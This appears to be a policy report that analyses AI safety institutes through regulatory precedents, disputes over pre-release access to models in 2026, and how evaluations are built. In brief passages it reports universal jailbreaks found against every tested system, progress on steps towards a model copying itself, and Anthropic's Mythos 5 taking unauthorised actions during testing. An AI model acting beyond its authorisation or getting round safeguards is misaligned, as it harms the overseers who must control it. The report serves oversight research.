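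Even a good review before approval misses things. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 through one of its faster routes. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, typically by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. These figures show how much a regulator can learn after release, though without a comparison group they don't show that faster approval was worse. When Congress renewed the fee law in 2007, after the Vioxx scandal, it strengthened oversight after approval by letting the FDA require further studies and label changes.

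### The UK's sandbox for financial firms

A regulatory sandbox lets firms try new products under a regulator's supervision, with limits and some relief from normal rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up the first one in 2015. The FCA assigns each firm a case officer, who helps it understand the rules and design a test. The firm then offers its product to a limited number of customers for about six months, reports to the FCA and can apply for permanent authorisation.

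Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the first five groups of firms in the FCA's sandbox, which accepted 118 of 375 applicants. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, than firms that were due to enter later. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. About 75% of sandbox firms were still operating at the end of the study, compared with 60% of similar firms that never took part. The effect on funding was larger for small, young firms and for investors from abroad, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that the sandbox helps by reassuring investors who know little about a firm and by explaining the rules to managers who don't know them.

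The FCA chose which firms entered the sandbox, so some of the benefit may come from that selection. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders but did not improve noticeably after taking part. Their funding comparison included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They found stronger evidence of benefits for the rest of the industry. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same line of business and raised more money, perhaps because they could copy arrangements the FCA had already accepted.

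These results all measure innovation, not safety. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers, and neither study counted the dangerous products the FCA caught or the customers who lost money. The sandbox is therefore good evidence that a regulator can accommodate new technology, but weak evidence that it can do so safely.

A sandbox also depends on the regulator's ordinary powers. The FCA can offer firms an easier route to market because they need its authorisation to sell many financial products. An AI safety institute without legal powers has no rules to relax. It could still advise developers and monitor a limited release, but a developer that found this inconvenient could release its model to everyone.

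### Pre-certifying software makers

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat. US device law dates largely from 1976 and suits hardware that changes slowly, but developers update software constantly. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme called Pre-Cert to assess companies instead of examining every product in full. A company with good engineering practices would get a faster review and then monitor how its software performed with real patients. Pre-Cert was meant to solve the pacing problem, since a regulator that trusts a company does not have to examine every update.

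Nine companies volunteered for the FDA's software precertification pilot, which ended in 2022 without leading to a permanent programme. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers. It had limited the pilot to nine companies because federal law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. It could also use the approach for only one route to market, which left few products to test. If it had classified a device under this approach, the new requirements would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

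The FDA could not make the nine companies provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but each supplied different information, which the FDA struggled to turn into a consistent method. Summarizing a company's assessment was also difficult, though not for legal reasons. When reviewers tried out summaries, they found that a short certificate or a full report could work, but a general summary raised more questions than it answered. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* quotes an outside commentator who thought the FDA also wanted more authority to request data after a product's release.

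Of these cases, this one most closely resembles an AI safety institute, because a public body relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily while it developed new methods. The FDA learned a lot about how software companies work but could not turn this into a system of oversight. But this was only one small pilot, and the FDA had an interest in asking for more power. An institute also has more freedom than the FDA in that it does not have to fit its tests into device classes that Congress created decades ago.

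In December 2022, Congress acted on a narrower version of the problem by letting device makers submit a plan for future changes along with their product. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it has long delegated part of this work to the manufacturers. Boeing employees, for example, check many of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, and the agency could hardly employ enough people to repeat their work.

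In March 2017 the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. After false sensor readings, one aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The staff also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific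 Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A regulator that relies on a company to do the checking may not know what to ask.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff thought this made matters worse, because a certification system needs repair if it approves an aircraft that crashes twice in five months. Part of the problem was that the rules let the FAA approve the MAX as an amendment to the certificate it had issued for the original 737 in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth variation on that aircraft, and each variation may look modest to a regulator even when the accumulated changes are large. AI developers also update their models many times, so an institute that tests only what a company calls a new model could make a similar mistake.

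The FAA also failed to act in time on what it learned after the aircraft entered service. Soon after the first crash, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it only warned pilots and waited for Boeing to repair the software until a second one crashed.

Democratic staff wrote the congressional report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. The report also covers only one disaster. Flying became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, when manufacturers were already doing much of the certification work. The case shows how delegation can fail, but we would need data on many more aircraft to say whether the FAA would have done better by checking everything itself.

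### Licensing fertility treatment

The UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has handled a series of controversial techniques without a comparable disaster. The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock studied the ethical questions and reported in 1984. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and the HFEA began work in 1991.

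Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Parliament banned a few things outright, such as keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days, and left the HFEA to decide on much of the rest. This let the HFEA deal with some new techniques without waiting for a new law. In 2001, for example, it agreed in principle that a clinic could select an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick brother or sister. A campaign group argued that the HFEA had no power to allow this, but the country's highest court ruled in the HFEA's favour in 2005.

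Britain had to change the law before clinics could offer mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy, and a mother can pass on faults in them that cause severe illness. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' genetic material into a donor egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not allow them to implant the resulting embryo. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit the technique through regulations. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) consulted the public and organised several expert reviews of the science, and in February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017 and decides each patient's case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born after the treatment and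 were developing normally.

The US Congress, by contrast, has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications for trials of this kind. An American doctor carried out the treatment in Mexico instead, and a child was born in 2016. The ban removed the American regulator from the process without stopping Americans from developing the technique. Britain allowed the treatment under close supervision, and Parliament's open debate and approval may also have made it more acceptable to the public.

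Eight children are too few to reveal uncommon harms, and some effects may appear only later in life. The licensing system was also slow, with nine years between the 2008 amendment and the first clinic's licence. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much useful research it delayed or drove abroad.

The HFEA is also much weaker where the act gives it no authority. For example, many clinics sell optional extras, such as additional tests or drugs, that have little evidence behind them. The HFEA publishes ratings of that evidence but cannot stop clinics from selling them. Although people often praise the HFEA for its flexibility, it had found its statute out of date by 2023, when it asked for a wider range of penalties, including fines, and for a law that could adapt more easily to new techniques.

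### Conditions for success and failure

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain why some regulators adapted better than others.

| Case | Own expertise | Legal power | Duty to revise | Feedback after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug reviews | Strong, with fees paying for part of it | Can refuse or withdraw a drug | Congress must renew the fee law every five years | Weak at first, stronger after 2007 |
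| UK financial sandbox | Case officers who know the rules | Can refuse authorisation | None specific to the sandbox | Firms report during and after the test |
| US software pilot | Growing, but drawn from nine firms | Could not demand extra information | None beyond the pilot's own reviews | Planned, but the FDA could not require it |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Depended heavily on Boeing | Could refuse or ground the aircraft | None fixed, though crash investigators recommend changes | Good information, but a late response |
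| UK fertility treatment | Own staff and outside scientific panels | Can refuse a licence | None fixed, though Parliament has amended the act | Clinics must report their treatments |

Legal power is not enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX or grounded it after the first crash. At first it seems to have lacked enough independent knowledge of the aircraft, and later it seems to have been unwilling to act on what it knew. In the software pilot, the FDA learned a good deal but had little power to act on it. The drug and fertility regulators had both expertise and power, and their records are better, though the combination can still fail badly, as it did with Vioxx.

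A formal duty to revise rules is less common than one might expect. Only the drug-fee law has a fixed schedule for revision. The fertility regulator adapted without one because its statute left room for decisions that Parliament had not foreseen, but when a technique fell outside the act, adapting depended on Parliament finding time to amend it. A fixed schedule is probably most useful for agencies that would rather leave their rules alone, as most would on the evidence of McCray and colleagues.

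These are five selected cases, so they can't show how often regulators adapt successfully. They do support a weaker version of premise 2, that some public bodies can adapt to new technology, usually when they have their own experts and someone with legal authority to act on what those experts find. AISI has the experts, but in most countries an institute's findings have no legal consequences. The precedents therefore favour an institute connected to a regulator over one that stands alone.

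### How far the analogy holds

Frontier AI is harder for regulators to adapt to than these technologies. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so a trial can measure whether patients with those conditions improve. A general-purpose AI model can write software and answer medical questions, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Drug regulation was weakest where it faced a similar problem, when doctors prescribed drugs for conditions the FDA had not approved. McCray and colleagues found that the FDA's old monitoring programme had been unable to provide systematic information about the benefits or risks of such uses.

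Because there are few AI developers, an institute can know every important company and study each of its models closely, which a restaurant regulator could not do. But fewer companies and models also provide less data. Researchers had more than 300 drugs to compare and still could not agree on whether deadlines made them less safe. An institute will have much less evidence about which of its tests predict real harm. It also risks depending on a few companies for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

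The most serious difference concerns mistakes that nobody can undo. Adaptive regulation depends on feedback, much of which comes from failures. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx and the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX prevented further deaths. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, withdrawing the model would not stop the disease. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. If regulators wait for the first accident, they may act too late to contain harms like these.

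This is a strong argument for testing before release, but it doesn't apply to every AI risk. Many failures will be small, such as bad advice or faulty code, and an institute can learn from them much as crash investigators learn from near misses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards within hours, whereas Boeing needed well over a year to return the 737 MAX to service. Such failures may therefore be easier to correct in AI than in a drug or an aircraft.

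Testing AI is also easier in some ways. A drug trial needs volunteers and can take years, while an institute can run the same test on a model thousands of times in a few days and repeat it on the next version. An institute can also put copies of a model through simulated emergencies that no ethics committee would allow with patients. It can therefore collect some kinds of evidence much faster than the FDA can, provided the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

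The slower precedents would not work for frontier models, because developers replace their best models every few months. Nine years between an enabling law and a clinic's licence may be reasonable for a treatment that affects future generations, but for AI even the FDA's ten-month review would often finish after a newer model had appeared. The FDA's power to approve a range of future changes in advance, which Congress gave it in 2022, is probably a better guide. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's safeguards and testing plan, and require a new review only when a model went beyond agreed limits. Somebody would still have to set those limits and check that the developer had kept to them.

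## Access to models without legal power

Premise 3 of the case for the institutes is that they can get access to the models that matter in time to test them. Most institutes rely on voluntary access, which developers can withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this for AISI.

### What counts as access

A company can truthfully say it gave an institute access to a model even if that access was very limited. Access varies on at least six dimensions. The last column of the table applies them to a hard case, in which a developer lends an institute a near-final model for three days under a confidentiality agreement.

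| Dimension | Why it matters | The three-day loan |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, the developer can still change the model or its safeguards | Before release, but late |
| Duration | Some tests take experts weeks | Long enough for automated tests, but not much else |
| Version | Results for one version may not hold for another | Close to the released model, but not identical |
| Removal of safeguards | Testers can see what the model is able to do, as well as what it will agree to do | Depends on the agreement |
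| Insight into training | Testers have a better idea where to look for problems | Probably none |
| Freedom to publish | Outsiders can check the results and learn from them | None without the developer's consent |

Some developers have given government testers extensive access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given them models at several stages of development, versions that the public could not use and internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Institutes have also worked with models that lack their usual safeguards. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model without the protections against hacking that the company puts on its general releases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

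The three-day loan is harder to classify. Automated tests might reveal a way past the safeguards, and the developer could probably still block it. But if the testers find nothing, they will have learned little, because a determined attacker will have months to look. They also could not publish a warning if the developer ignored them.

Whether access is adequate therefore depends on what the institute wants to find out. For the purposes of premise 3, an institute has access if it gets a model early enough, for long enough and in the right form to answer its question, and is allowed to tell someone who can act on the answer. By this definition, the three-day loan is adequate for a last check on safeguards but not for assessing the model's risks.

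### From promises to agreements

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test their next models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that, despite this promise, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to give AISI a model before release, and only Google DeepMind had come close. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country.

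Access improved later that year. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. By December the US and UK institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the US agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

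The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, filling the most obvious gaps in its coverage. Its own evaluations are generally unclassified, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* says the agreements also allow tests in classified settings. CAISI will also study models with reduced or removed safeguards.

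By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, which shows that developers were cooperating regularly, but not how long CAISI had each model or which version it saw. CAISI also examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which didn't require the developer's cooperation because anyone can download the model's weights. With an open model, testers can take as long as they want, remove the safeguards and publish freely. But without the developer's help, they get the model only after its release.

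### The US order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access, led by national security agencies instead of CAISI. It has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
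3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The draft that Trump refused to sign allowed 90 days but was otherwise the same in substance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In both versions the period comes before release to the partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

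This arrangement is much better than a three-day loan in timing and duration, but weaker in other respects. The White House order allows nondisclosure requirements, so the public may never learn the results. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Even the developer may learn little from the assessment of its model, which could leave it unaware of flaws it needs to repair. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that agencies have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", have no deadline for replying to them and give them little chance to challenge a designation. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss important risks if a major developer declined to take part or if the review was too short.

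Commentators disagreed about how much the refusal of mandatory licensing meant. The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system anyway, because such a system would need a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous model. Wilson Sonsini pointed out a more immediate gap, which is that the refusal does not mention export controls. A model that the NSA singles out for its hacking ability is an obvious candidate for them.

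### How the administration has applied the order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly released version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, the controls removed the models from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

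OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Later that month, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most sensitive models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

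The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. This may spare small developers a burden, but it leaves out models that nobody can recall once they are released. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published, and reported that open-source developers had mostly missed the private preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

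Critics on the left and right think the scheme amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that OpenAI accepted the government's request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and the critics concede that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration did use a legal power against one developer, and another changed its launch at the government's request two weeks later, so the scheme looks less voluntary in practice than on paper. But it lacks the published criteria and appeals process of an ordinary licensing system.

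CAISI has no power over developers, but they know that other parts of the US government do. That threat may well have made them more cooperative, which makes the US record weaker evidence for voluntary access. But Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case government interventions, without clear rules, that create major uncertainty for the industry.

### How AISI lost access and regained it

AISI's position is more precarious because most of the companies it depends on answer to another government. This had caused few visible problems until September 2026. AISI received an early version of Mythos from Anthropic in April and later tested Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations.

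On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the Financial Times' report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared that US companies were becoming protectionist, though the Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and noted that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

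Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available on the same day. AISI could presumably study Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but Fable 5.1 blocks some sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows vetted researchers to do. AISI had therefore lost the chance to suggest fixes before launch, as well as access to the version that would best show what the model could do without those blocks.

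Politico published a likely explanation on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

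The request fits the June order, which also puts the US government ahead of other partners. The official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. That could be true even though AISI had tested Astra, if the US agencies had already finished with that model. It is less clear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had said at launch that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners, which suggests that the request was the cause. But the company had also paused some outside cybersecurity tests after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during AISI's testing that summer. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision.

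On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration was again allowing American developers to give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treated this as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation.

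Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days, at least for approved partners. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require them to, so it did not guarantee that AISI would receive Mythos 5.1.

### Cooperation against reliability

Defenders of voluntary access argue that it encourages companies to cooperate and is faster than legislation. A company that trusts an institute may show it unfinished safeguards and have its own engineers explain them, which would be hard to require by law in useful detail. Anthropic has said that government testers' findings informed changes to its defences. The US institute had agreements with two leading developers within ten months of its founding, whereas Congress was still considering bills on compulsory testing in 2026.

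Most of the evidence for deep cooperation comes from the companies themselves, and nobody knows how much they would have shared under a legal duty. Voluntary cooperation can also be uneven, as it was in the FDA's software pilot.

The opposing argument is that voluntary access fails when it is needed most, because a developer has the strongest reason to refuse when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result. A high rate of access can therefore be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release ten models, nine with a 1% chance of a serious flaw and one with a 20% chance. If they withhold only the riskiest one, the institute sees 90% of the models but only 31% of the expected flaws (9 ÷ 29).

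The 2026 episode supports part of this argument. AISI had special reason to test Mythos 5.1, because it was highly capable and lacked some of the usual blocks. But nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a flaw, since it gave the model to American testers. The more likely obstacle was the US government, which wanted to see the most sensitive models first. If governments increasingly treat such models as security assets, AISI will tend to lose access to the ones it most wants to examine. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, made a similar argument and called any UK strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

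That forecast may be too pessimistic. AISI tested several other leading models in 2026, and the US government dropped its request within weeks. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, which gives American companies a reason to keep working with it. Premise 3 therefore holds for AISI with most important models, but AISI can't rely on it for any particular one. Smaller institutes have less expertise to offer developers, so they can probably rely on it even less.

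### Could a UK law have compelled access?

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the episode that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could pass such a law, since it can impose duties on foreign companies that do business in Britain, and courts could enforce fines against their British offices and income. It is less clear whether a law would have got Mythos 5.1 to AISI while the White House wanted it withheld.

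The simplest law would make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. To cover it, Parliament would have needed to require any company selling AI in Britain to give AISI access even to the models it does not sell there. A company might respond by leaving the British market or launching its products there later, either of which would hurt British users.

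A broad British law might still have helped when the White House had only made a request, because Anthropic had no evident legal duty to comply and the law would have given it a reason to refuse. But the administration could have replaced the request with export controls, as it had done to Anthropic in June. The company would then have had to break either British or American law. It would almost certainly have obeyed American law, because its headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States. A British law would have more force against Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though its parent company is American.

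Britain's dispute with Apple is a precedent in which a clear statute and a large market were not enough to secure access once the US government took the company's side. In early 2025 the British government used an existing surveillance law to demand access to encrypted data that Apple's customers had stored online. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead of building a way in. American officials objected to the demand, and that August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop it.

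The EU's experience supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. The EU has legal powers over AI developers that Britain lacks, yet its cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not have access to Mythos 5.1. That agency does not enforce the AI Act, so this was not a test of the Act's powers.

A UK statute would help most when companies promise access but are slow to provide it, as happened in 2024. It would help much less when a developer's own government objects. In that case, Britain would need an agreement with the United States about when AISI may see a new model.

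## What the tests find and how far they can be trusted

Premise 4 of the case for the institutes is that their tests help predict what models will do in real use. Most of the public evidence comes from AISI, which had studied more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025 and publishes many of its results.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI model and how. For example, a criminal with little training might use a model to break into a company's network and steal its data. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they test the abilities the crime would require, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving from one computer to the next.

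They then design tasks to test these abilities. A common hacking task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness. A model that finds the flag has presumably exploited the weakness. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model has to chain many steps. In chemistry and biology, AISI asks open-ended questions and sets longer assignments, such as writing instructions for a laboratory procedure.

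AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, software it wrote and released publicly in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the results. For a capture-the-flag challenge, the dataset contains the instructions and the correct flag. The solver gives the model a command line on an isolated computer, shows it the result of each command and lets it continue until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. The scorer compares the answer with the flag. Testers can run the same challenge on a new model by changing one setting, and outsiders can repeat any test AISI publishes. AISI has since released dozens of ready-made tests, along with tools for isolating AI agents and for reading the long transcripts they produce.

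The score also depends on how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a problem in steps. In its first published tests, AISI (2024) gave models a command line, a file editor and a way to run Python programs, and added specialised hacking software for the harder challenges.

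Elicitation can change a result considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model. Without any change to the model itself, its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It also needed only about 13% as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to reach a 25% success rate. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, and even how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A score therefore means little unless the testers say how much computing power the model could use.

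Marking a laboratory procedure requires judgement, unlike checking a flag. AISI has two AI models score each procedure out of 10, and a score below 5 means the procedure lacks at least one essential component. It has also tried some of the procedures in a real laboratory to check the scores. AI markers can still be wrong, and AISI treats checking them as a research problem.

Testers also need to know how well people do on the same tests. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model that gets half of them right in each subject scores above the experts. The human comparison for hacking is less exact, because AISI estimates how much experience a person would need for each task, from less than a year to more than ten years, instead of measuring how well people do.

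In the last step, reporting, AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, and the Trends Report combines results to show general trends without ranking companies. Secrecy is sensible for questions about growing viruses, and it keeps the answers out of future training data, but it also means outsiders have to take much of the work on trust.

### What AISI has found

The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The table gives some of its main results.

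| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | About 60% above it in 2025 |
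| Expert time needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The best models' biology score, 60% above the experts' 38%, is about 61%, so they still got many questions wrong. AISI's most useful biology result probably comes from a study in which non-experts tried to write instructions for producing live virus in a laboratory, some with the help of frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would imply about 34% of the AI group. This is much better evidence about misuse than a quiz score because it measures what the model adds to what people could already do.

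When AISI tested safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the time needed to find one shows that some companies had made jailbreaking much harder, but other systems could still be jailbroken with simple tricks that anyone could look up. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. The 7-hour figure may overstate the protection, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

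Models have become much better at hacking since the 2025 figures. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI also measures how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 it found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run and have safeguards that are easy to bypass. If the gap stays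 this small, good safeguards on a closed model may give defenders only about half a year before attackers can get similar help from an open one.

But when progress speeds up, a model that is five months behind can be as far behind in ability as one that was eight months behind before. AISI found that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling about every eight months in 2025 and faster in 2026.

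### The Zero Energy range

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route that an attacker could use. It also followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design.

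AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in anyway, solving the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11, at a median of $429. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

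AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. Both Astra models already score 100%, so the range is now of little use for distinguishing strong models from even stronger ones.

The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, which could have made the test easier, or harder because there were fewer ways in. AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The result is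 therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get in from outside.

### What a result proves

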